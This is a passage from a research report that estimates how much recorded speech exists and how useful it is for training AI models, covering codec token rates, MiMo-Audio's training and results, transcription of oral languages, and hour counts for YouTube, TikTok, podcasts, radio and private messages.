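The TaDiCodec row includes 48 bits a second for the transcript that its decoder needs. Even so, switching from EnCodec to TaDiCodec would cut the apparent stock by a factor of eleven, although the recordings would be the same. In an appendix to its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected that tokens would eventually become roughly proportional to the information in each medium, which would probably lower its audio figure.

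Compression has a limit when the decoder has no transcript. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) describes codecs that encode sound in progressively longer slices, called frames. At 12.5 frames a second, a speech recogniser got 7 percent of the words in the rebuilt audio wrong. The error rate rose to 29 percent at about 3 frames and 375 bits a second, and to 63 percent at 1.6 frames and 192 bits a second. These codecs lost words at bit rates well above the 39 bits a second that Coupé and colleagues measured. Current methods are far from storing only the language in a recording, so part of the extra bit rate is due to technical limits.

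The number of frames can also fall much faster than the number of bits. ZipCodec uses 6.25 frames a second, but each frame contains 64 symbols of 2 bits. One trillion seconds of audio could therefore count as 6 trillion tokens by frames, 50 trillion by bits or 400 trillion by symbols. An estimate of the stock of audio tokens could be off by a factor of 64 if it doesn't specify which count it uses.

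### The cost of learning from thin data

Audio's low density means that training on it takes more computation, because a model of a given size does about the same amount of computation for every token it processes. If someone states a fact in a five-second sentence, the transcript has about 15 tokens, while the audio has 500 at 100 tokens a second. Each pass over the audio therefore takes about 33 times as much computation as a pass over the transcript.

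If a developer used audio for a third of the 18 trillion tokens in a compute-optimal run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the model would train on about 17 million hours of speech. Transcripts of that speech would contain only 180 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the run's total. The same low density of words weakens the earlier calculation that 100 trillion audio tokens support 1.8 times the computation. That calculation shows how much computation the data could absorb, but much of it would go into modelling the sound.

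Engineers can reduce the computation that audio requires by giving the model fewer units that each cover more sound. Lu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Speech-Text Transformer*, started with 25 audio tokens a second and used a small network to merge every four into one patch. The main model then processed about 6 units a second, only twice the rate of a transcript. A third of the training data alternated between speech and text, and the rest was text alone.

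Patching saved about 20 percent of the total computation on the same recordings and text. Accuracy on a spoken version of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, rose from 40.2 to 45.5 percent in the best version, which began with patches matched to words and switched to fixed groups of four. Scores on the written test also improved. The main model learned more from a quarter as many speech units, which suggests that the number of audio tokens is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

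## The case for training on speech for what text leaves out

Counting speech in tokens, by either method, measures how much text a recording could replace. Some developers want speech for a different reason, which is that recordings contain things people rarely write down and a model therefore cannot learn from text. If they are right, speech would be worth training on even if the web held ten times as much writing.

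The most practical argument is that companies want to sell models that can hold a spoken conversation. A voice assistant is usually a cascade of three programs: one transcribes the user, a text model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. The text model receives only the transcript, so it cannot use the sound of the user's voice to detect that they are upset or to distinguish a pause for thought from the end of a turn. Yadavalli and colleagues found that most of the information about sarcasm and emotion is in the sound.

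Another argument for training on speech is that it includes everyday talk that people don't write down, such as giving directions, settling quarrels and explaining repairs. *The Common Pile v0.1* includes YouTube transcripts partly so that models can learn how people converse. But the recordings that are easiest to collect in bulk are often the least conversational. *ASR-Generated Text for Language Model Pre-training Applied to Speech Tasks* (2022) describes FlauBERT-Oral, a French text model trained on machine transcripts of 350,000 hours of television and radio, or about 4 billion tokens at an ordinary speaking pace. Its developers warned that the material leans heavily towards news, much of which presenters read from a script.

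### How Xiaomi built MiMo-Audio

The main evidence for this view comes from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that the company trained on more than 100 million hours of audio, about ten times as much as any earlier open speech model. GPT-3 inspired the work. It learned only to predict text but could then do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, an ability called few-shot learning. Xiaomi's researchers expected the same ability to appear in speech if the audio tokens kept nearly all of the sound and there was enough data.

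The recordings include podcasts, audiobooks, news broadcasts, interviews and conferences. The researchers also mention "hundreds of millions of hours", which may refer to the collection before filtering. Their token counts fit the lower figure, since the longer of two training stages used 2.4 trillion units of audio at 6.25 units a second, or 107 million hours.

An automated pipeline standardised the audio, identified who was speaking when, found the stretches of speech, transcribed them and rated the sound quality. One model then scored each transcript for conversational quality, density of knowledge and logical reasoning. Another described what the transcript left out, such as the timbre of the voice, the emotional style and the background. The researchers used these labels to discard noisy, poor or unsafe segments and favour the best of those that remained. Scoring for knowledge and reasoning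 may have removed some of the small talk that makes speech different from writing, although scoring for conversational quality would have favoured it.

MiMo-Audio's codec divides each second into 25 frames and represents each frame with 8 codes, which makes 200 audio tokens a second. The researchers call this approach lossless, but at 1,550 bits a second it loses some of the sound. The codec still rebuilt speech more faithfully than the six others they tested. Like the Latent Speech-Text Transformer, MiMo-Audio groups its audio into patches. Each patch contains four frames, so the main model handles only 6.25 patches a second. When the model generates speech, a small network expands each patch back into codes.

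Training began with a finished text model, MiMo-7B. In the first stage, the model took speech as input but learned to predict only text, including transcripts and descriptions of the sound. In the second, it also learned to produce speech. It alternates between five text tokens and five patches of sound, so it generates the words as text alongside the audio.

### The sudden appearance of few-shot abilities

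The researchers tested few-shot learning by giving the model 16 examples of a task and then a new case. For voice conversion, each example was a pair of recordings in which two people said the same sentence. The new case was a recording of the first person saying something else, which the model had to convert to the second person's voice. Other tasks included changing the emotion or speed of a recording, removing noise, and translating spoken English into spoken Chinese.

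The researchers tracked four scores during training: voice conversion, speech translation, spoken answers to written exam questions, and spoken answers to exam questions read aloud. All four stayed near zero until about 0.7 trillion tokens, then rose sharply, then slowly, and levelled off. They call this a "GPT-3 moment" for speech.

The result shows that a model can pick up speech tasks from examples, but it is weaker evidence that doing so takes 100 million hours. All four tests require spoken output, which the model began to learn only in the second stage, so the 0.7 trillion tokens presumably count from there. Until the model could produce intelligible speech, it would have failed all four tests whatever else it had learned, which may be why the scores rose together. By the time they rose, it had processed about 15 million hours of second-stage audio if the token count includes text,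 or 31 million if it does not. Xiaomi reports no comparison model trained for equally long on fewer recordings, so we can't tell whether the abilities depend on the variety of the data or only on the length of training.

### What the scores measure

Xiaomi's main test, SpeechMMLU, has 8,549 exam questions in 34 subjects. The researchers took the questions from a written test and converted them to audio with a speech synthesiser. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for MiMo-Audio and three other open models before they were tuned to follow instructions.

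| Model | Text question, text answer | Spoken question, text answer | Text question, spoken answer | Spoken question, spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | 72.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 69.1 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 74.1 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.7 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 71.1 | 29.9 | 16.7 | 31.9 |

MiMo-Audio loses 3.4 points when the questions and answers are spoken instead of written, while the next best model loses 22.3. This is a large advance for anyone building a voice assistant. But the questions cover school and university subjects that the underlying text model had already learned about from writing. The test measures how well the model can use that knowledge when it listens and speaks, and provides little evidence of what it learned from the recordings.

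A better test of listening is MMAU, which has questions about speech, music and everyday sounds. MiMo-Audio scored 66.0 percent, ahead of Step-Audio 2 mini at 60.3. After instruction tuning it reached 74.9 percent, against 71.8 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a harder version of the test, Gemini scored 59.2 percent and MiMo-Audio 53.4. More data did not make MiMo-Audio the best at transcription. It got 3.5 percent of words wrong on a standard set of English audiobook recordings, compared with 1.9 percent for Step-Audio 2 mini.

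The evidence on conversation consists mostly of demonstrations. Given the start of a recording, MiMo-Audio can continue a debate between two people with consistent voices and opinions, or add cheers from the audience to a talk show. To train it as an assistant, though, Xiaomi took the content of the dialogues mainly from written text, which its researchers rewrote in a more colloquial style and turned into audio with a speech synthesiser. The synthesiser had been trained on more than 7 million hours of data, so the model still learned how to sound from recordings. The finished assistant mispronounced some words, and its voice and style sometimes shifted during a conversation.

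### Whether speech improves anything besides speech

If a model learns something general about people or the world from recordings, its written answers should improve too. Xiaomi instead reports a "minor degradation" in text performance. It gives no SpeechMMLU score for the original text model, so the size of the loss is unclear. Xiaomi also tried to limit the loss by using text for half of the 7.6 trillion tokens in the two training stages.

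Supporters can reply that exams in subjects such as chemistry or law do not measure what a model might learn from speech. Hearing thousands of arguments and apologies might help it write dialogue or judge how a message will come across. This is plausible, but the published MiMo-Audio results include no test of either skill.

The loss may also be avoidable. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the larger version of Alibaba's more recent speech model performed about as well on image tasks as a related model without audio, and better on video. It also beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on VoiceBench, a test of spoken dialogue. These results suggest that a model can be trained on audio without losing other skills, but they do not show that audio training improves its writing.

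### Whether the models use the voice

Speech models may also owe their success to the text model inside them. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested this by comparing each of three open speech models with a cascade, in which the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the audio and the same text model that the speech model contains answers from the transcript. A speech model that gets more from the audio than a transcript provides should answer differently from its cascade.

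One of the models, Ultravox, behaved much like its cascade. When both misjudged the topic of a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. Billa then removed the information about text from the internal workings of Ultravox and a second model, Qwen2-Audio, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Both had in effect been transcribing the speech internally. Ultravox had also kept information about pitch and loudness, but removing it lowered the model's scores on emotion and sarcasm by only 3 to 4 points.

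Qwen2-Audio was more distinctive and often disagreed with its cascade. Removing pitch and loudness lowered its emotion score by 18 points, but removing random information lowered it even more, so the drop does not prove that the model used tone. Its accuracy on sarcasm was 52.8 percent, barely better than guessing.

The best evidence that sound helped came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which identified sarcasm in 68.1 percent of television clips, compared with 60.0 percent for the best cascade. The two did equally well on emotion. Gemini may have done better on sarcasm only because it contains a better text model, and Billa could not build a matching cascade to rule this out.

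Billa did not test MiMo-Audio, and all the models in the study are now old. Supporters can also argue from the study that the information about tone is present, but training does too little to make the models use it. Billa suggests training on pairs of recordings with the same words but different tones, so that the transcript is no help. Xiaomi's descriptions of emotion and timbre serve a similar purpose. Even so, MiMo-Audio's second training stage gave each text token a weight of 100 and the eight codes in a frame of sound a combined weight of 36, so training still strongly favored getting the words right first.

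### Languages with more talk than writing

Speech could matter most for languages in which people write little. *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (2025) argues that mainly oral languages often have rich audio archives and look poor in data only because developers count text. Odoom, Garcia and colleagues (2024) have collected radio speech in 48 such languages. *A Practitioner's Guide to Building ASR Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) notes that untranscribed speech may also be easier to find than text in Scottish Gaelic.

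This does not hold for every small language. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025) points out that written languages often have more text than speech online, and that one website has Bible translations in more than 2,300 languages. The project gathered 4.8 million words of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, from the web, which would take 570 hours to say at an ordinary speaking pace.

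Turning an archive into text requires a program that can transcribe the language. The broadest attempt is Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system had covered. It first learned the sounds of speech from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio, then trained on transcribed recordings. The researchers put the transcribed recordings at 120,710 hours, although the sources they list add up to about 178,000. For 348 languages, they commissioned new recordings, aiming for ten hours per language, in which native speakers spoke freely in answer to open questions.

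In one evaluation of 1,570 languages, the largest model got at most 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of them. But among languages with less than ten hours of transcribed training speech, only 36 percent met that standard, and the average error rate was 18 percent. Even a 10 percent error rate is high for training text. If the errors fell at random, about 40 percent of five-letter words would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so fewer words would be affected.

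Everyday talk is harder still to transcribe. One version of Meta's system averaged a character error rate of 2.9 percent on clean recordings by a few readers per language, but 20.3 percent on the newly commissioned unscripted speech. The two tests cover different languages, which probably explains part of the gap. Training data is another likely cause, because the only transcribed speech in many languages is scripture. *DONDO* (2026), a set of speech recognition models for 27 African language varieties, relies mainly on readings of religious texts, which its developers acknowledge do not represent conversation.

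Help from other languages is limited too. Given ten transcribed examples, Meta's system could transcribe languages it had never trained on with a character error rate of 14.4 percent, which is useful where almost no other data exists. But *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) found that first training on forty small languages gave no consistent advantage in a new language once the model had even 25 clips of it. Accurate transcription seems to require recordings of each language.

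### Training text models on the transcripts

Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *From Speech to Text Corpora*, tried to create training text from YouTube videos in two West African languages. For Fongbe, spoken mainly in Benin, they adapted a speech recogniser using 12 hours of transcribed speech and reduced its word error rate to 9.5 percent on sentences read aloud. It did much worse on YouTube videos. Native speakers rated its transcripts 36.5 out of 100 on average and found only a fifth of them acceptable. Transcripts in Hausa, which has far more speakers and training data, averaged 57.4, and three fifths were acceptable.

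The researchers also could not rely on the recogniser's confidence scores to find its mistakes. Its scores were higher in Fongbe than the other program's were in Hausa, because a wrong tone mark in Fongbe often produces a plausible word with the wrong meaning. The study did not train a language model on the transcripts.

A team in Uganda transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station and added the transcripts to the training text for two language models (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025, *Sunflower*). The models translated better than leading commercial systems in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages. The larger model scored 0.435 for translation into English on a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 0.408 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

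How much the radio contributed is unclear, because the training text also included printed books, Bible translations, news and machine-translated English, and the team did not train a version without the transcripts. Five hundred hours of talk is about 25 million characters, or roughly 3 percent of the training text. Volunteers also found that the models generally did not understand slang, which talk shows might have taught them.

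Translation can supply much more text than transcribed speech. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes a training collection for 22 Indian languages with 163 billion tokens of machine-generated text, mostly translated from English, and only 1.2 billion tokens of transcribed speech. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) presents training text in all 22 languages made entirely by translating English documents. But translation works only if a program already handles the language well. The translated text also keeps the content of the English originals, so it cannot supply the local knowledge and ways of speaking that make the recordings attractive.

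The transcripts in the 2024 collection also show how unevenly recorded speech is distributed across languages. Hindi, which already had 12 billion tokens of verified text from other sources, accounts for 72 percent of the transcripts, and seven languages have none. But even a small amount of speech can matter for a language with little other text. For Santali, spoken mainly in eastern India, speech supplied about 200,000 tokens and the web only 60,000. Speech more than tripled the supply, but the total is still only about the length of a long novel.

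Transcription cannot help where a language has no agreed spelling. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) describes languages with no standard script, no writers and at most a handful of readers. Meta left out languages without an established writing system. A model would have to learn these languages from sound alone. In *Speech Language Models for Under-Represented Languages* (2025), Sy, Doucouré and colleagues partly did this for Wolof, a West African language, by training on spontaneous speech and connecting the resulting model to a text model. Their system became better at transcription and could translate speech, but it needed an existing Wolof text model.

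Learning a language without support from text may take far more audio than most communities have. MiMo-Audio began with a capable text model and still trained on at least 15 million hours of audio before its few-shot speech abilities appeared. That is more than three times the untranscribed audio Meta gathered for all of its 1,600 languages.

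## How many hours of speech have been recorded

Fifteen million hours of audio is more than most small language communities can obtain, but it is less than 1 percent of the amount on YouTube. YouTube probably holds more public speech than all other sources combined, so the accuracy of a worldwide count depends mostly on how well researchers can measure that site.

### Counting YouTube by guessing addresses

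YouTube's search results and recommendations favour popular videos, so researchers who collect videos by browsing get an unrepresentative sample. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Dialing for Videos* by guessing web addresses at random.

Every YouTube address ends in an 11-character code. Ten of the characters can each take 64 values and the last can take 16, which makes 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18.4 quintillion, possible codes. YouTube appears to assign them at random, so the share of guesses that find a video should match the share of codes in use:

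$$\text{number of videos} \approx 2^{64} \times \frac{\text{videos found}}{\text{codes tried}}$$

Almost all the codes are empty. In *How big is YouTube?*, Zuckerman (2023) explains that the team found ways to test roughly 32,000 codes with each search. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) describes one of them, which was to search for capital and small letters at the same time. Even so, only about one search in 50,000 found a video, or one video for every 1.6 billion codes, which implies about 11.5 billion videos. These inputs are rounded, and the team's published estimate for the end of 2022 was about 10 billion.

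A university computing cluster took months to find about 10,000 videos this way. With a sample of that size, the sampling error in the total would be only a percent or two. The error could be larger if the codes are not random or if the search misses some public videos.

Later checks support the method. An older, much faster technique, proposed by Zhou and colleagues in 2011, searches for the first few characters of a code followed by a hyphen and collects up to 20 matching videos at once. Its samples resembled those from the slow method, so the team now uses it to update the count. In April 2025, YouTube announced that users had uploaded more than 20 billion videos. The researchers ran their program again the next day and got 19.4 billion. The two figures agree well, given that YouTube's may include private or deleted videos and the researchers' method finds only public ones. *TubeStats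 and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) presents tools the group has since built to let others draw random samples from YouTube and TikTok.

### From videos to hours

YouTube had about 14.7 billion public videos in mid-2024. At the mean length of 615 seconds that Educating Silicon used, they would run for 2.5 billion hours. Zuckerman and McGrady used a newer mean of 558 seconds and got 2.3 billion hours. TechSpot puts the typical video at only 64 seconds, with more than a third of all videos under 33 seconds.

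The number of videos has almost doubled since then, but the number of hours has hardly changed. Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia estimated there were 29 billion videos at the end of 2025, with a combined length of 280,000 years. That is about 2.45 billion hours, or an average of five minutes per video. More than 90 percent of new uploads are Shorts, vertical videos that can last up to three minutes, according to IBC.

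Omdia's total of 2.3 billion hours may be a little low. At 500 hours of uploads a minute, YouTube grows by about 260 million hours a year, which would have raised the total to roughly 2.7 billion by the end of 2025. Connock's *YouTube at 20* implies a similar rate, with YouTube gaining 2,400 hours of video every five minutes, as much as BBC Studios produces in a year.

Omdia's count of videos, on the other hand, may be high. YouTube still gave the upload rate as "over 20 million videos" a day in 2026. At exactly 20 million a day, the 19.4 billion videos of April 2025 would have grown to about 24.5 billion by the end of the year. But an extra 4.5 billion Shorts of 30 seconds each would add only about 40 million hours, so the difference barely affects the total. For the end of 2025, 2.5 billion hours, give or take a tenth, is still a reasonable estimate.

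### How much of YouTube is talk

The researchers also watched a thousand of their random videos. About 97 percent had sound, and 41 percent were entirely or almost entirely music. Multiplying 2.5 billion hours by the 54 percent share of videos with speech in the first minute gives about 1.4 billion hours of speech. Educating Silicon's figure of one quarter gives about 0.6 billion.

Both calculations apply a share of videos to a total number of hours, which is accurate only if videos with speech are about as long as the rest. A few very long videos can skew the result. For *One Platform, Four Languages*, McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) collected 246,381 random videos and reported the distribution of lengths for those in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. Half of the English videos were shorter than two minutes and only 12 percent were longer than 20, but the mean was more than ten minutes.

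The 12 percent of videos that run over 20 minutes account for most of the hours. Even if every shorter video were as long as its published length band allows, so that a video of between five and ten minutes counted as ten, the shorter videos would contribute only about 250 seconds to the mean of 635 seconds. The videos over 20 minutes must therefore account for at least 60 percent of all English hours, and more realistic lengths for the shorter ones put the share near 70 percent.

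The amount of speech on YouTube therefore depends mainly on how much is in the long videos, which were a small part of the thousand that the researchers watched. If about 100 of the thousand ran over 20 minutes, the estimated share of long videos with speech would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The coders also recorded only whether someone spoke in the first minute, which is weak evidence of how much speech there is in the remaining two hours of a livestream.

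The total depends on how much of the time in long videos is speech. In Reimagining the Internet's *There are 14 billion videos on YouTube*, Zheng, a member of the research team, recalled seeing many church sermons and video games in the random sample. A sermon is nearly all talk, while a recorded game may have none. Suppose that two thirds of YouTube's hours are in videos over 20 minutes, and that 54 percent of the remaining time is speech. YouTube then holds about 0.9 billion hours of speech if a quarter of the time in the long videos is speech, and about 1.8 billion if four fifths is.

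Games were the largest subject in the hand-checked sample, at nearly 30 percent of videos. According to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), some were clips without narration, while many showed friends playing together with their microphones on. Their conversation is real, but much of it makes little sense without the picture, and there may be long silences between remarks.

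Software could in principle measure the speech in every long video, but the results so far are unreliable. McGrady and colleagues used Whisper to identify the language of each video in their four-language study, then had people who knew the languages check samples. Whisper labelled 92,851 videos as English, but only 36 percent of them reached the confidence level that the checks had shown to be dependable. The share was 63 percent for Hindi and 86 percent for Spanish. Songs, background noise and mixed languages make the language harder to identify. The checkers also counted singing as language, so even the dependable labels do not separate talk from music. More than half of the hand-checked videos with speech had music playing under it.

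Counting videos instead of hours also gives a misleading estimate of how much each language is spoken on the site. Among videos with a detectable language, 32 percent are in English and 10.5 percent in Hindi. But the average Hindi video lasts 196 seconds, less than a third as long as the average English one. Hindi therefore has about a third as many videos as English but only about a tenth as many hours.

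### TikTok

The blog Educating Silicon estimated that TikTok had about 250 billion videos in 2024. It started from the 163 billion uploads that TikTok's transparency reports showed between July 2020 and December 2023, and extrapolated to cover the earlier and later months. It assumed that a video lasts 35 to 40 seconds and that 18 percent of videos contain speech, which is the share of YouTube videos in which someone talks to the camera. At 35 seconds per video, this comes to about 440 million hours of speech, or 4.9 trillion transcript tokens.

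TikTok clips are much shorter. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) collected almost everything posted in one hour of April 2024, plus one minute from each hour of a full day, and found a mean length of about 20.5 seconds.

TikTok's codes, unlike YouTube's, are predictable. The first half of each code records the second in which someone created the post, and the next part appears to record the millisecond. The rest follows a limited set of patterns, some of them tied to particular data centres. This leaves only 504 possible codes per millisecond, so the researchers could try them all. Covering one hour of posts took about 1.8 billion requests. The whole collection took five months, and they estimate that it captured more than 99 percent of available posts.

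They calculated that users created 269 million posts in a day. That is 98 billion a year, compared with the 70 billion in Educating Silicon's estimate. But much of this material soon disappears from public view. Of the 12 million posts created in the sampled hour, the team could retrieve 5.2 million, or 43 percent. Users had deleted about 23 percent of the posts in the combined samples and made another 23 percent private, and TikTok was still reviewing about 7 percent. The share of posts that had gone rose the longer the team waited to request them, from 12 percent after 26 days to 20 percent after 215.

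Applying the shorter length and the 43 percent survival rate to 250 billion videos gives

$$\frac{250 \times 10^{9} \times 20.5\ \text{seconds} \times 0.43}{3{,}600} \approx 610\ \text{million hours}$$

If 18 percent of this time is speech, TikTok held about 110 million hours of speech in 2024, a quarter of the earlier figure. If the share is 54 percent, as it is for the first minute of YouTube videos, the total is about 330 million. The 18 percent share may be too low, because people talking directly to the camera formed one of the largest groups when Steel and colleagues sorted the videos by subject. But a survival rate measured within months of posting probably overstates how many of the older videos remain.

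TikTok's stock is also growing much faster than YouTube's in percentage terms. At the rates measured in April 2024, surviving public posts add about 240 million hours a year, close to YouTube's 260 million, to a far smaller collection. By late 2026, TikTok's public videos may total about 1.2 billion hours, double the 2024 total.

### Podcasts

Podcasts are nearly all talk, so their hours of speech can be estimated from the number and length of episodes. In 2024, Educating Silicon estimated that there were 100 million episodes, rounding up from a tracker's count of 94 million on Apple's podcast service. Some directories listed as many as 150 million, but Educating Silicon considered them less reliable. At an assumed 40 minutes per episode, the total is 67 million to 100 million hours, or 0.75 to 1.1 trillion transcript tokens.

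The average episode length is the less reliable input. If the true average were 30 minutes, 100 million episodes would total only 50 million hours. A directory can also still list a show whose recordings are no longer online.

Podcasts would make up between a quarter and 70 percent of the 140 to 280 million hours of audio in Epoch AI's estimate. Even the higher podcast estimate is a sixth of the lowest plausible figure for YouTube. Podcasts may still be more valuable per hour than YouTube videos, since the speakers usually have decent microphones and talk for most of the recording.

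### Television and radio

Television supplies little speech because programmes are expensive to make. British broadcasters produce about 27,000 hours of domestic programmes a year, and YouTube users upload that much video in less than an hour. Fifty years at that rate would total 1.35 million hours, but broadcasters made less in the past, so the actual total is lower.

Educating Silicon guessed that developers could obtain about 50 billion words of television from around the world, and that all the world's television archives might contain a few hundred billion. At 140 words a minute, 50 billion words is about 6 million hours of talk. The archives, if they contain 300 billion words, hold about 36 million hours.

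These figures count distinct programmes, but some archives store everything that a channel broadcasts. France's Institut national de l'audiovisuel, a national archive, records broadcasts continuously. A channel fills 8,760 hours a year, so an archive that recorded 100 channels for ten years would hold 8.8 million hours, more than Educating Silicon's entire estimate for television. Much of it would be repeats, advertisements and music, but live news and discussion programmes could add a lot of speech that a count of distinct programmes misses.

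Radio stations broadcast far more talk than television stations do but keep less of it. The blog Educating Silicon assumed that 15 percent of the world's 44,000 to 66,000 radio stations broadcast mostly speech, and that each of these produces ten hours of new material a day. Those assumptions imply 24 to 36 million hours a year, or 200 to 300 billion words, though the blog's own estimate is 160 billion words a year. If stations had saved ten years of output at that lower rate, their archives would hold about 190 million hours.

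There is little sign that they did. The largest collections Educating Silicon could find were the radio archive of the BBC and the British Library, with a few million items, and the radio section of the Internet Archive, with about half a million. It estimated that together these contain no more than a few billion words, or around half a million hours. Its worldwide guess was 500 billion words, or 60 million hours, so it assumed that smaller collections hold more than a hundred times as much as the largest ones it found.

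The estimate for the large collections may be too low. It assumes only about a thousand words, or seven minutes of speech, per item. If the average item is a half-hour programme, the collections hold nearly 2 million hours. The blog also omits substantial archives, such as the 350,000 hours of French broadcasts used for FlauBERT-Oral. But even with both corrections, the known recordings come to only a few percent of 60 million hours. The rest may be on undigitised tapes or station servers, or may not exist at all.

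This uncertainty has little effect on the worldwide total. If the true figure for radio were zero, the count of public speech would fall by 3 to 7 percent. A local station's archive could matter much more for a language in which few people make online videos.

### Voice messages and phone calls

People send each other far more recorded speech than they publish. WhatsApp announced in 2022 that its users sent an average of 7 billion voice messages a day. A footnote in Epoch AI's 2024 study mistakenly gives this as the number per year.

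WhatsApp did not say how long the messages were. If they average 15 seconds, they total 29 million hours a day and 10.6 billion hours a year, about four times the length of all public YouTube videos combined. An average of five seconds would lower the yearly total to 3.5 billion hours, and 30 seconds would raise it to 21 billion.

A 15-second voice message contains about 35 words, six times as many as the average typed WhatsApp message. At that length, all the voice messages sent in a day would total about 245 billion words, two fifths of the 600 billion words a day that Educating Silicon estimated for typed messages on all the major apps.

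How much of this speech still exists depends on how long people keep their messages. For typed messages, Educating Silicon assumed that phones and backup services store three quarters of the total and that the history goes back about three years. If the same is true of voice messages, WhatsApp users have about 24 billion hours in storage, or 270 trillion transcript tokens. That would be almost as much as the effective stock of public text, but the messages are end-to-end encrypted, so WhatsApp cannot listen to them.

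Phone calls contain still more speech, but hardly anyone records them. Educating Silicon cites estimates that people make 13.5 billion calls a day, averaging 1.8 minutes each. It counts only one minute of talk per call, to exclude time on hold and spam. A year of calls would then contain about 82 billion hours of speech, or 920 trillion transcript tokens.

Some governments have recorded calls on a large scale. From 2011, the US National Security Agency's MYSTIC programme kept 30 days of calls for entire countries, including the Bahamas and Afghanistan. It is unclear whether the programme still runs. Educating Silicon calculated that storing a tenth of the world's calls over a year would yield about 70 trillion words. That is roughly 8 billion hours, several times as much speech as there is on YouTube, but there is no evidence that such an archive exists.

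### Copies and machine-made voices

Adding up the platforms' totals counts some recordings more than once. Many podcasters also post their shows on YouTube, broadcasters upload clips from their programmes, and people share the same short video on TikTok and as a YouTube Short. In the hand-checked YouTube sample, about 5 percent of the videos were obviously someone else's work, such as a scene from a film.

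The sizes of the sources limit how much such copying can inflate the total. If every podcast and broadcast in the count were also on YouTube, removing the copies would lower the public total by 9 to 15 percent. If half of the 29 billion videos on YouTube were 30-second Shorts, they would total about 120 million hours, only part of which is speech. Even if all of these Shorts were copies of TikTok videos, removing them would lower the worldwide total by well under a tenth.

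Repetition within TikTok could be a larger problem. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) lists lip-syncing first among the kinds of video TikTok is known for. Users in these videos mouth the words of an existing recording, so thousands of clips may share one soundtrack. Removing clips with duplicate audio would probably eliminate a much larger share of TikTok than of YouTube.

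Software also produces some of the voices. Steel and colleagues found that 0.5 percent of TikTok posts carried a label for AI-generated content in April 2024. The label also covers images, video and filters, so only some of the labelled posts had machine-made voices. But the team also found AI-generated posts without the label, and AI tools have improved greatly since then. Omdia lists AI-generated content, Shorts and the Indian market among the main causes of YouTube's growth in 2025, but doesn't give the share of uploads that are AI-generated.

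Most older recordings predate cheap voice generators, so machine-made speech mainly affects new uploads. Uploads from 2023 to 2025 make up about 30 percent of YouTube's hours. If a fifth of the speech in them were machine-made, the share for the whole site would be about 6 percent. Each year of new uploads would raise that share. A developer who wanted only human speech might come to prefer older recordings.

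Automated accounts can add many posts to a platform even without synthetic voices. In the hour that Steel and colleagues studied, the five busiest accounts each posted between 1,500 and 6,000 times. Their posts averaged 1.9 views and made up 0.28 percent of everything the team retrieved.

### The total by source

The public sources contained about 0.9 to 1.8 billion speech hours in 2024. Educating Silicon's total of 1.2 billion falls inside this range, although its figure for TikTok was probably too high. If YouTube and TikTok kept growing at the rates given above, the total would have risen by about a third by late 2026. The top of the range would then equal 28 trillion transcript tokens, still less than a tenth of the effective stock of text.

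The count leaves out some large platforms that host a lot of video, including Instagram, Facebook and Chinese services such as Douyin, China's version of TikTok. If these platforms together hold as much speech as TikTok, they would add 12 to 18 percent to the 2024 total.

| Source | Speech hours | Transcript tokens | Least certain input |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.6 to 1.4 billion | 7 to 15 trillion | Share of speech in long videos |
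| TikTok, 2024 | 110 to 330 million | 1.2 to 3.7 trillion | Share of videos with speech |
| Podcasts | 67 to 100 million | 0.75 to 1.1 trillion | Average length |
| Radio archives | 60 million | 0.7 trillion | Whether the recordings exist |
| Television archives | 6 million | 0.07 trillion | Archives of whole channels |
| **Public total, 2024** | **0.9 to 1.8 billion** | **10 to 21 trillion** | Share of speech on YouTube |
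| **Public total, projected to late 2026** | **1.1 to 2.5 billion** | **13 to 28 trillion** | Growth since 2024 |
| WhatsApp voice messages, one year | 10.6 billion | 120 trillion | Average length |
| WhatsApp voice messages in storage | 24 billion | 270 trillion | How long users keep them |
| Phone calls, one year (mostly unrecorded) | 82 billion | 920 trillion | Minutes of talk per call |

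## How many hours models already train on

In *MiMo-Audio*, Xiaomi reports training on more than 100 million hours of audio, about a twelfth of the 1.2 billion hours of public speech that the blog Educating Silicon counted. Three years earlier, one of the largest sets of transcribed speech held 680,000 hours. These two training figures count different things, but if taken at face value, they imply growth of more than fivefold a year, which would use up public speech by the middle of 2027. Other comparisons give much slower growth.

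### Transcripts found on the web

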